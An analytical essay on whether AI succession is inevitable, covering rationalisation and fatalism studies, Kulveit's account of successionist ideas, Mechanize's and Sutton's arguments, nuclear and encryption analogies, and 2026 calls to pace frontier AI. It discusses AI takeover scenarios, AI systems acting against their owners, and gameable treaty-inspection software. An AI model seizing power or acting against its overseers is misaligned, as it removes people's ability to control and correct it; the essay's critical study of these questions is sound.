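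That would matter a great deal to the charge of self-fulfilment, but the evidence for it is thin. The first experiment had about 25 people in each group and the second about 32. Laurin and colleagues also doubted that people would rationalise just anything. If a government suddenly announced that it would arrange all marriages, they suggested, people might find this too abhorrent to accept however certain it was. People would presumably find human extinction too abhorrent as well, though they might accept a comfortable retirement under the care of machines.

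### Before and after a change

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin studied rationalisation outside the laboratory and reported that it increases when an expected change happens. San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014, and residents surveyed just after the ban took effect liked it better than residents surveyed just before. The comparison is weak because the two groups were made up of different people and were small, with 29 surveyed before and 50 after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

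Her other two studies each surveyed the same people more than once. Shortly before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers in the province estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Those surveyed again after the ban took effect remembered smoking there less than they had first said, while those surveyed again just before it did not change their estimates. Laurin also surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

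The closest thing to a replication supports the pattern but offers a different explanation. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm examined surveys on smoking bans in several European countries, seatbelt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands. They then ran experiments in Britain and Germany in which half the participants read that a rule was about to start and half that it had been in place for a year. In both the surveys and the experiments, resistance was much stronger before the rule started, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). The researchers attribute this to a shift in attention from what people will personally lose, before a rule starts, to what society gains afterwards. If so, people who come to accept a rule need not be deceiving themselves.

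Laurin and Kay both draw on system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see existing arrangements as fair. Other work based on this theory has replicated less well. A 2010 study of 41 students suggested that people with this motive would do more for the environment if doing so was presented as a way to protect the American way of life. Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 567 adults in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. They found some effect on signing petitions but none on what people said they intended to do.

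Laurin's subjects shifted their attitudes most once the change had arrived. This makes the finding hard to apply to AI succession, because a belief that succession is inevitable can help bring it about only through what people do beforehand.

### Telling people that nothing can be done

On 27 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Joseph Hayes and Laura Clerk tested an argument very similar to the prudential case for welcoming AI successors. Some of their American participants read an essay whose author called the virus unstoppable and preferred to let it run its course so that life could return to normal sooner. Others read that social distancing worked, as it had in China and South Korea, and would allow time to develop a vaccine. A control group read nothing. After exclusions, 851 participants remained.

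*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) found that more fatalistic people were much less willing to keep their distance from others and support lockdowns. The correlation was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It is probably inflated because the fatalism questionnaire also asked whether distancing was a good way to fight the virus, so the two measures partly captured the same opinion.

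The essays give better evidence about causes. The fatalistic essay made readers more fatalistic by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), but they supported precautions exactly as much as the control group did. The hopeful essay raised support for precautions by 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment was too small to show that fatalistic talk is harmless. If fatalism lowers support as strongly as the correlation implies, a rise of 0.17 in fatalism would lower support by 0.17 × 0.78, or about 0.13 standard deviations, but a study of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 or more. Both essays also began with a frightening paragraph about how many people the virus would kill, which the control group never saw. Fear may have made readers more careful and so hidden some of the discouragement. Comparing the two essays with each other avoids this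 problem. Readers of the hopeful essay were clearly more willing to act than readers of the fatalistic one, though this comparison can't show whether the hopeful essay raised willingness or the fatalistic essay lowered it.

Research on climate change has also produced mixed results. In *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 98 people read that climate change was intractable and 83 read something neutral. The first group was less inclined to adopt a low-carbon lifestyle. But by "intractable", Xiang and colleagues meant that one person's actions achieve little. This is the neighbour's claim that "I cannot stop it", which can be true even when "we cannot stop it" is false. They also found that Chinese students with a more collectivist outlook saw the problem as less intractable and were more likely to act. People who think of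 a task as shared may be less troubled by their own small part in it.

Gloomy messages differ from claims of inevitability, because a writer can describe how terrible an outcome would be without saying that nobody can avoid it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages of doom did the most to make people share climate information on social media. But none of the eleven approaches increased the effort participants put into a tree-planting task, and about half reduced it. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* also tested a gloomy text, about the consequences of inaction. Its readers were no more willing to do tedious work for the environment than people who read neutral information, and slightly less willing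 when the researchers pooled all their data.

O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed. Those who found its doom-laden headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the climate. But everyone saw such headlines, so the result can't show that the headlines put anyone off. People who already had little interest in climate action may have been quicker to suspect manipulation.

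These studies make it plausible that telling people their efforts are useless slightly weakens their willingness to act. They don't support the idea that one fatalistic essay makes active people passive. Years of hearing the same thing from employers, friends and presidents might have a larger effect, but no experiment of this kind lasts long enough to test this.

### The missing experiment on AI

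Researchers have often surveyed the public about AI policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI development and for banning AI smarter than humans, and compared that support with how risky people thought AI was and whom they trusted. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that Europeans' support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether they thought existing EU rules were adequate. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose from pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in purpose, drafter (governments or technology firms), and scope (national or international).

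Survey questions about support for a ban on superintelligence measure what people want, which may differ from what they think is possible. Someone who strongly supports a worldwide ban but is sure that no government will ever enforce one can give the same answer as someone who expects the ban to pass. No known survey tests whether believing that advanced AI can be stopped predicts support for a pause, and no known experiment changes that belief and measures the effects.

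In a simple experiment, every participant would first read the same description of succession, so that all were equally alarmed. One group would then read that succession will happen whatever anyone does, a second that it is very likely but that an agreement between governments could still prevent it, and a third that experts are evenly divided. A control group would read no forecast. The researchers would ask separately about p(R), the chance of succession if humanity resists it, and p(W), the chance if humanity welcomes it, since a single question would mix the two. They would also ask how desirable succession seemed, to test for rationalisation.

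A study of beliefs about AI succession would need to measure behaviour as well as stated opinions. Researchers could ask participants to divide a real payment between themselves and a group that campaigns for a pause, or to decide whether to write to their representative, and then contact them again some months later. If the effect is as small as the pandemic study suggests, about 0.13 standard deviations, the researchers would need roughly 930 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. It would be harder to recruit engineers, investors and legislators as well as the general public, but the study would need them because their choices affect succession far more.

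### Kulveit's account of the builders

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a theory of why arguments for AI succession spread, leaving aside whether they are true. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could escape human control, he writes, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Holding both thoughts while speeding up the technology causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this discomfort to spread whether or not they are true.

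Kulveit lists other sources of discomfort: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and a habit of equating technology with progress. An idea that relieved all of them would tell builders that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Someone could construct it from ideas that already circulate. Contempt for humanity makes its replacement less sad, talk of AIs as our children makes them seem like rightful heirs, and belief in inevitability makes defeat seem like destiny. Kulveit admits that builders more often reassure themselves by saying that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first.

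The essay contains no data, but its theory could be tested. Kulveit thinks the pressure grows as people get closer to advanced AI, both in time and in their social circles. If he is right, engineers should become more favourable to succession after they join a leading laboratory. It would not be enough to find that engineers there favour succession more than outsiders do, since people who like the idea have more reason to apply.

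The evidence for cognitive dissonance theory is also weaker than it used to be. In a classic dissonance experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that their opinion will shift more if they felt free to refuse. When many laboratories repeated the procedure together, attitudes shifted whether or not people had a choice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Builders may still adjust their views to fit their work, but the result casts doubt on the explanation that they do so because they feel responsible for it. The tuition study may support Kulveit's argument better, because its students adjusted their views even though they had no say in their fees.

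A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that one could write much the same thing about AI safety, and that it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The parallel is easy to imagine, since a person frightened by AI may find relief in a community that shares the fear, and a flattering role as one of the few who saw the danger and tried to save the world. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar worries about the spread of ideas of doom, and had notes for an essay on them. He did offer some direct arguments against succession in an appendix, such as that most people want their children to inherit the future.

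In 2025 Kulveit applied the theory to Mechanize's founders. He suggested that their essay, with its image of a stream running down to the valley floor, was what happens when clever people do harm and their minds supply reasons to feel heroic. He pointed out that two years earlier one of the founders, Matthew Barnett, had described a future in which people gradually hand all power to AIs whose values drift away from theirs. Barnett had called this future somewhat likely and very bad, and had mentioned using AI to foresee the problem and prevent it. Kulveit thought this had been forgotten by the time of the later essay.

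Barnett answered that his views had changed, but less than Kulveit inferred. He still regarded the scenario as his best guess about how AI could go wrong. He said he had mistakenly used "disempowerment" to mean both AIs seizing power by force, which he objected to, and people willingly handing power over through law and trade, which he thought would probably be good, or at least not bad. He wanted to speed up AI because it could bring medical advances that save billions of lives, and he doubted that a pause would make a violent takeover much less likely. Another participant thought the founders had held similar opinions well before they started the company, which counts against the idea that the company led them to those opinions.

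The exchange shows that Barnett's case for moving quickly depends mainly on benefits. If Kulveit convinced him that succession was avoidable, Barnett would still want the cures. But nobody can tell from such an exchange whether he rationalised, since a person who had done so would offer his reasons just as sincerely.

Barnett's motives wouldn't tell us whether he is right, either. A man may believe his house is worth a million pounds because he wants it to be, and still be correct. But motives can affect how much weight to give someone's word. Suppose believing that succession is inevitable makes an AI company engineer's job easier, so the engineer would have an 80 per cent chance of calling it inevitable if it were and a 70 per cent chance if it were not. The engineer's word should then hardly change anyone's mind. If the second figure were 20 per cent, the engineer would be four times as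 likely to call succession inevitable if it were as if it were not. The engineer's arguments, unlike the testimony, are as good or bad as they would be coming from anyone else. The same applies to a safety researcher whose salary and friendships depend on the danger being real.

### From speed limits to AI

The most transferable finding is that people rationalise outcomes that affect them. Voters without a party and students facing a trivial change in fees did not rationalise the outcome. For much of the public, AI succession may be as remote as a small fee change, in which case calling it inevitable would do little to make them like it. Employees of AI companies have far more at stake and are among the few whose decisions could alter the outcome, so a modest effect on them could matter more than a large one on everybody else.

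The certainty in these experiments is harder to reproduce with AI succession. A psychologist can convince students that a speed limit is certain by saying that the government has passed it. Nobody has the authority to make succession certain in that way, and many people who hear that it can't be stopped won't believe it. They may defend what they stand to lose, as the drivers did when a ban was only very likely. The studies therefore leave open the possibility that claims of inevitability provoke opposition outside the AI industry while reassuring people inside it.

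Rationalisation could also lead people to accept limits on AI, since the smokers and drivers in these studies were getting used to regulation. If the same thing happened with AI, opposition to a pause or a strict licensing law would peak just before it took effect, and many of those who had called it intolerable would soon find they could live with it. An AI company with billions of dollars invested would adapt less easily than an Ontario smoker, and would be better able to get the law repealed. But a legislator who reads a poll taken before the vote will probably overestimate how much the public would still object once the law was in force.

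## How well the claim of inevitability is supported

Mechanize's founders make the most detailed argument for anything like the inevitability premise. In "The future of AI is already written", Barnett and colleagues use the history of technology to argue that people can delay a sufficiently useful invention but can't forgo it.

### Simultaneous invention and convergence

Different people often make the same invention at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, also studied such cases and thought they were the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues find that AI technology, too, gets built soon after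 it becomes feasible. They estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. But Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium and nobody was trying to stop them, so we can't infer what would have happened if every chemist, and every government that paid for chemistry, had agreed to leave the problem alone. The record also omits inventions that people considered and dropped, since nobody files a patent for those. The supply of computing power explains why nobody trained GPT-4 in 2015, but not why anyone had to train it by 2022. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the design behind modern language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable.

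Mechanize's founders also cite societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. The founders draw a parallel with the eyes of humans and octopuses, which evolved independently but work in much the same way. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society facing the problem will find.

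They include the wheel among these shared solutions, but Drago calls it a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never built a cart, although the Maya had a paved causeway more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

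Mechanize could reply that all of this happened in a poorly connected world. A society without carts could survive while its neighbours had none either, but it did not survive for long once Europeans arrived with carts, ships and guns. Competition today is worldwide and fast, so a useful technology is much less likely to remain a toy. This reply is plausible, but it bases inevitability on competition rather than on the nature of technology, and people can sometimes agree to limit competition.

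### Nuclear weapons, cloning and encryption

Many countries restrict nuclear power, which seems to show that people can refuse a useful technology. Barnett and colleagues answer that refusal is easy when coal, gas and hydroelectric dams can do the same job. They propose looking instead at technologies with no substitute. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which several countries developed and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit their spread.

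Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than well-informed people had feared. In March 1963, when four countries had tested them, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later there are nine. Borretti's *On Inevitability* names Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland among the countries that once wanted the bomb, and none of them has it. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and his figures described what might happen if such efforts failed. A forecast like his can help prevent what it predicts, as the forecast of a wheat glut can.

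Even so, Mechanize's founders have a strong point. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons did not rid the world of them, and none of the five largest nuclear powers has given them up. If a single superintelligence could take over, an agreement that limited the number of builders to nine would have failed completely. Preventing succession by stopping everyone from building one would be harder than anything the non-proliferation treaty has achieved. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so governments have held back from *using* a technology they would not abandon. Rules on what AI may decide would also restrict use, though an AI system might act against its owner's wishes, which a warhead can't do.

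Humanity has refused outright to clone people, and Barnett and colleagues admit that this appears to be a genuine counterexample. They discount it because a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) lists more technologies that humanity has declined to develop or stopped advancing, including heritable changes to human DNA and advanced biological weapons. Biological weapons are the most relevant to AI, because weapons are supposed to give a quick advantage. Most states renounced them in a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. This suggests that states can agree on norms against a technology, but also that a state can secretly break them.

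The example of encryption supports Mechanize's claim better. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition to stop its export, and promoted a "Clipper Chip" that would have let the government decrypt communications. According to Mechanize's founders, these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Software is harder to control than nuclear weapons because copying it costs nothing and a copy fits on a disk, whereas a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can count and guard.

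Like building a nuclear bomb, training a leading AI model requires large, specialised facilities, in this case enormous data centres full of specialised chips. Once trained, the model is more like encryption software, because its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are a file that anyone with access can copy. Controls are therefore much more likely to work before a model exists than after somebody has published or stolen it.

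Drago also turns the point about substitutes against Mechanize. He writes that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until governments and investors paid to develop solar and wind power that could compete on cost. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on what people decided to fund twenty years earlier. Drago wants them to fund AI that assists workers, as well as narrow systems that are superhuman at one kind of task. The analogy is weak because electricity from a solar panel is identical to electricity from coal, whereas an AI that assists workers is a different product from one that fully replaces them. By Mechanize's reasoning the replacement wins, since a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.

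His most serious charge is that nothing could prove Mechanize wrong. If people develop a technology, the founders can say it offered a decisive advantage, and if people don't, they can say it didn't matter enough. The founders could answer that they have named two tests that anyone can apply in advance: whether a substitute exists, and how quickly the advantage arrives. By those tests, their theory would be in trouble if people knew how to build profitable, fully autonomous workers and refused to do so. But they give no deadline, saying only that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", so even a refusal lasting five hundred years would be consistent with the theory. The charge is therefore correct about their claim that nobody can restrain such technologies for good, though it is unfair to their general account of which technologies are hard to restrain.

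The blogger keller shares much of the outlook of people who argue for inevitability, but rejects their conclusion. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller agrees that technology largely determines what a society is like, but argues that a tendency towards an outcome doesn't guarantee it, just as plenty of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, not the sea. Keller also thinks that how an inevitable change happens matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

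### From full automation to succession

Barnett and colleagues argue that machines will do all the work, but this would not necessarily give machines power. In Qatar, foreign workers do most of the work and a small minority of citizens keep political control. People could in principle live off the labour of machines and keep control in the same way.

To get from automation to succession, a defender has to extend the cleaning robot example to decisions. A company that waits for a human to approve each contract will lose business to one that lets its AI sign at once, and an army that waits for a human to approve each shot may lose the war. On this view, people give up authority one profitable step at a time, and eventually they can't take it back. A government could block many of these steps by requiring every company in its territory to get human approval, so that none gains by skipping it,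 but it can't impose the same rule on a foreign army.

The extension also creates a problem for Mechanize's general rule, which is about any technology that gives overwhelming advantages "to those who adopt it". As in the race between governments, machines that took power from their makers would give those makers no lasting advantage. The defender's best answer is that the advantage comes first and the loss later, so leaders who look only a few years ahead will always take the next step. Leaders may well behave this way, but the answer relies on their being short-sighted, and people could become less short-sighted if they believed a warning about the loss.

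### Sutton's four steps, one at a time

Mechanize's founders mostly leave readers to infer that power will pass to AI, but Sutton makes this a step in his argument. Each of his steps could fail separately, so it is worth asking how much each one depends on what people believe and choose.

Sutton's claim that humanity has no unified point of view is true today, but preventing succession may not require one. Countries that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An AI agreement would likewise need common ground only on AI. As in the stag hunt, where people cooperate only if they expect others to, a widespread belief that agreement is impossible would make it less likely. Sutton could reply that CFCs had affordable substitutes and gave nobody military power, which is a fair reason to expect an AI treaty to be much harder.

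The prediction that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works depends much less on belief. Curiosity is widespread, the work can be done in many countries, and nobody can make a published result secret again. Belief affects when researchers will succeed, through funding and careers, but Sutton predicts only that they will "eventually". His argument may not need this step. In the interview with Patel, he contrasted children, whom people produce without understanding how their minds work, with designed intelligence that people do understand. But today's developers have built very capable systems without that understanding, so machines could take over before anyone figures out how intelligence works.

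Sutton's third step, that researchers won't stop at the human level, is a prediction about a choice. They may find it hard to stop, because no clear line marks the human level and systems pass it in one subject after another. But the companies know what they are building, and so do the governments that could forbid it.

Support for the last step, from intelligence to power, is mixed. Among humans the step often fails, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Sutton himself told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. He can reply that people differ far less from each other than from a superintelligence, and that chimpanzees did not choose to let humans run the world. Human beliefs might hardly matter once machines are that far ahead, but they matter a good deal while machines still get their money, access and authority from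 people.

If Sutton's argument needs all four steps, its conclusion can't be more certain than the least certain of them. Suppose a reader gives the first step a 90 per cent chance, and each later step a 90 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Succession could happen in other ways, so the reader's total might be higher, but Sutton's argument alone would not justify calling succession inevitable. Two of the steps would also become less likely if people tried to prevent it.

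### When competition decides the outcome

Both Mechanize and Sutton rely on competition among people who can't agree to stop. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when such competition would settle the future. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

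Assadi's historical example, the spread of farming, is a better precedent for succession than the telephone. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, so most people probably would not have chosen to switch to farming. But farming fed more people per acre, and larger groups won the fights over land. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming. Assadi imagines something similar happening to digital minds that copy and modify themselves. They might compete until they had lost every trait that did not help them win, possibly including consciousness.

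He identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, and strong coordination between states could do the same. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors and live as it liked, as the Andaman islanders did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is bound to happen when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

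P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

With invented figures of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the product is about 0.5. Assadi uses the formula to show that nobody should be very confident that humanity will choose its future, but it counts equally against confidence that humanity won't. Someone who thought each condition equally likely to be absent would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each absence for those absences to make the outcome 95 per cent likely. Preventive effort would also try to create one of the conditions, so a figure that assumes no effort can't be used as p(R).

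The formula also does not give the probability of succession. A world government might choose to hand power to AI, and that succession would not be an evolutionary future. Assadi also treats a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI as a separate danger. His conditions apply most directly to gradual succession, in which competition makes people delegate more and more to AI.

Coordination seems the most promising of the three for AI, but Assadi explains why it is difficult. Rivals may hide how strong they are, and no court can hold a sovereign state to its promises. One proposal, originally designed for environmental treaties, is for each country to deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it cheats. Inspection is harder to arrange. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write code for checking nuclear warheads that looked honest but would let one side cheat. The winning program could mistake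 an object containing very little nuclear material for a real warhead. An AI treaty that relied on software to inspect data centres would face the same problem. Better technology might make promises easier to verify, but Assadi warns that it might make deception easier instead.

If defending is easier than attacking, a country without advanced AI might stay secure even if it falls far behind, as Mechanize warns it would. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A nuclear-armed country might similarly give up some AI, grow more slowly and remain very hard to conquer. It would lose that protection if someone else used AI to find a way to block its missiles.

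Assadi's view of prevention gives the inevitability premise some support. He measures a problem's tractability by how much the best achievable effort would lower its probability, and he expects that reduction to be small for competitive futures. If the reason for worry is that leaders have little power over history, they probably have little power to solve the problem either. He adds that a world government strong enough to stop competition could become a permanent tyranny. A defender of the prudential case can fairly cite both points, though Assadi concludes only that an evolutionary future is possible.

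### Few developers, high costs and a short lead

By late 2026 AI was improving extremely fast. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This is strong evidence for the technical half of Sutton's argument. There was much less reason than in 2022 to expect machines to stall well below human ability.

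The political half of the claim is less clear, given the small number of developers and the enormous costs that Borretti stresses in *On Inevitability*. A treaty about AI in 2026 would have needed fewer parties than the one on nuclear weapons, and the expense would make projects harder to hide. In 2024 Aguirre proposed taking advantage of these conditions by setting hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train or run a model, with security features in the chips to verify compliance. He estimated that training GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ operations. A fixed limit would become less effective over time, however, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

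The few companies that first reach a given level of ability also do not stay alone there for long. The best models with publicly available weights were only some months behind the leaders. Suppose the gap is six months and the leading companies agree to stop. If everyone else continues at the same speed, they will catch up in six months and then move ahead. They might go more slowly without leaders to copy, but a lasting halt would still have to include them. A 90-day delay would use up only half of the lead. High costs and the small number of leading developers therefore make a brief slowdown quite feasible, but a permanent stop would be much harder.

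### The calls to slow down in 2026

Some of the people Sutton expected not to stop have asked for a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if they had to, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

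The letter describes largely the same situation as Sutton does. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. But they treat this as a problem to solve, while Sutton treats it as a fixed premise. If the signatories would really slow down provided that everyone else did, they are in a stag hunt, not the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing a letter is easy, so it is modest evidence that their employers would slow down.

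By 9 September OpenAI was asking for someone to slow the race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments to govern the pace of AI together with industry, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

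Amodei got a voluntary version of part of what he had called for. On 29 September President Trump, who had rejected Amodei's call, and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In October Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that people in Washington were losing patience with AI leaders altogether.

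On 30 November Amodei tried again, outlining a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the laboratories, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and provide a way to pace the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their reasoning is close to Sutton's step from intelligence to power, but they use it to argue for limiting the intelligence.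 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, adding that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and he doubts that the industry should set its own pace. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps competitors from overtaking it. That is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's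 law, but it does not make restraint less feasible, since an agreement that benefits its signatories is more likely to last.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, by VandeHei and Allen's count, the United States had no new laws and no real enforcement. This is a poor result for people who hoped that agreement among the laboratories would be enough, but it is weak evidence that legislation is impossible, because Congress seldom passes a major law on any subject in eleven weeks. Besides suspending two Anthropic models that summer, the government had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026). But controls on release do not stop a company from training stronger models and using them internally. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released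 safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. A delay is a bigger sacrifice for a company than a signature, so it is better evidence that a leading developer can restrain itself, at least briefly. His proposed 90-day waiting period would slow progress more. If a company produces a new generation every six months, the wait would extend that to nine months. Progress that would have taken four years would then take six, leaving two more years for alignment work and negotiation.

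Amodei does not think humanity could stop. He calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. But he also says that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, and he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He therefore believes something close to Mechanize's claim about the technology, but does not accept that who ends up in charge is inevitable. His judgement that a pause is infeasible depends heavily on what China would do, and there is little evidence either way. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires the two governments to cooperate, though far less than a treaty to limit AI would.

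## How much the case for welcome depends on inevitability

Nobody knows how likely a serious effort to prevent succession would be to fail. But people can work out how likely failure would have to be for welcoming succession to be the better choice, and that threshold shows how much the prudential case depends on inevitability.

### When effort is worth its cost

These calculations measure each outcome by how much people lose compared with a future in which humans stay in charge, and all the figures are illustrative. Suppose that a succession people welcomed is a loss of 60. A succession they tried and failed to stop is a loss of 90, because they get the conflict Sutton warns about and worse terms afterwards. Preventive effort carries a loss of 5 whether or not it works, because it uses up money and talent and holds back some useful technology.

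If succession is certain once people welcome it, p(W) is 1 and they lose 60. If they make a serious effort to prevent it, they can expect to lose 90 × p(R) + 5. Effort is therefore the better choice when

90 × p(R) + 5 < 60,

which means when p(R) is below about 0.61. If effort fails half the time, people who make it expect to lose 50, and they have chosen well. If it fails 80 per cent of the time, they expect to lose 77 and would have done better to give in.

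A defender of the prudential case needs to show only that p(R) is above 0.61, not that succession is certain. But that threshold depends heavily on how much worse a resisted succession would be.

| Loss from a resisted succession | Effort is better if p(R) is below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.92 |
| 90 | 0.61 |
| 120 | 0.46 |
| 180 | 0.31 |

If the machines would treat people no worse for having resisted, trying to prevent succession is worthwhile even with a one in ten chance of success. If failed resistance would triple the loss, people should welcome succession even when resistance would probably prevent it. The case for welcome could then succeed without inevitability, but it would need strong evidence that failed resistance leads to disaster. Sutton's warning about AIs held in an inferior position gives some reason to fear this, but it doesn't apply to a treaty that stops anyone from building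 such AIs.

Some preventive effort might even make a later succession less bad. Alignment researchers who fail to keep humans in charge may still leave behind machines that treat humans decently. If their work reduced the loss from a resisted succession to 50, people who made the effort would lose at most 55, compared with 60 if they welcomed succession. Effort would then be the better choice even if it were certain not to prevent succession.

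The defender may also be unsure whether succession is inevitable. Suppose she thinks p(R) is 1 if nothing people do would matter, and 0.4 otherwise. Under the original figures, she should welcome succession once she is more than about 35 per cent confident that nothing would matter. If resistance would not worsen the terms, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent. So she can make a prudential case while doubting its first premise, if she has good reason to think resistance is dangerous.

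### One probability for two courses of action

People who discuss succession usually give a single probability for it. If they use that figure, p, for both courses of action, the expected loss is 60p from welcoming succession and 90p + 5 from resisting it. The loss from resisting is larger at every value of p. It is 90.5 compared with 57 when p is 0.95, and 5.9 compared with 0.6 when p is 0.01. Anyone who reasoned this way would oppose all preventive effort even if succession had only a 1% chance of happening.

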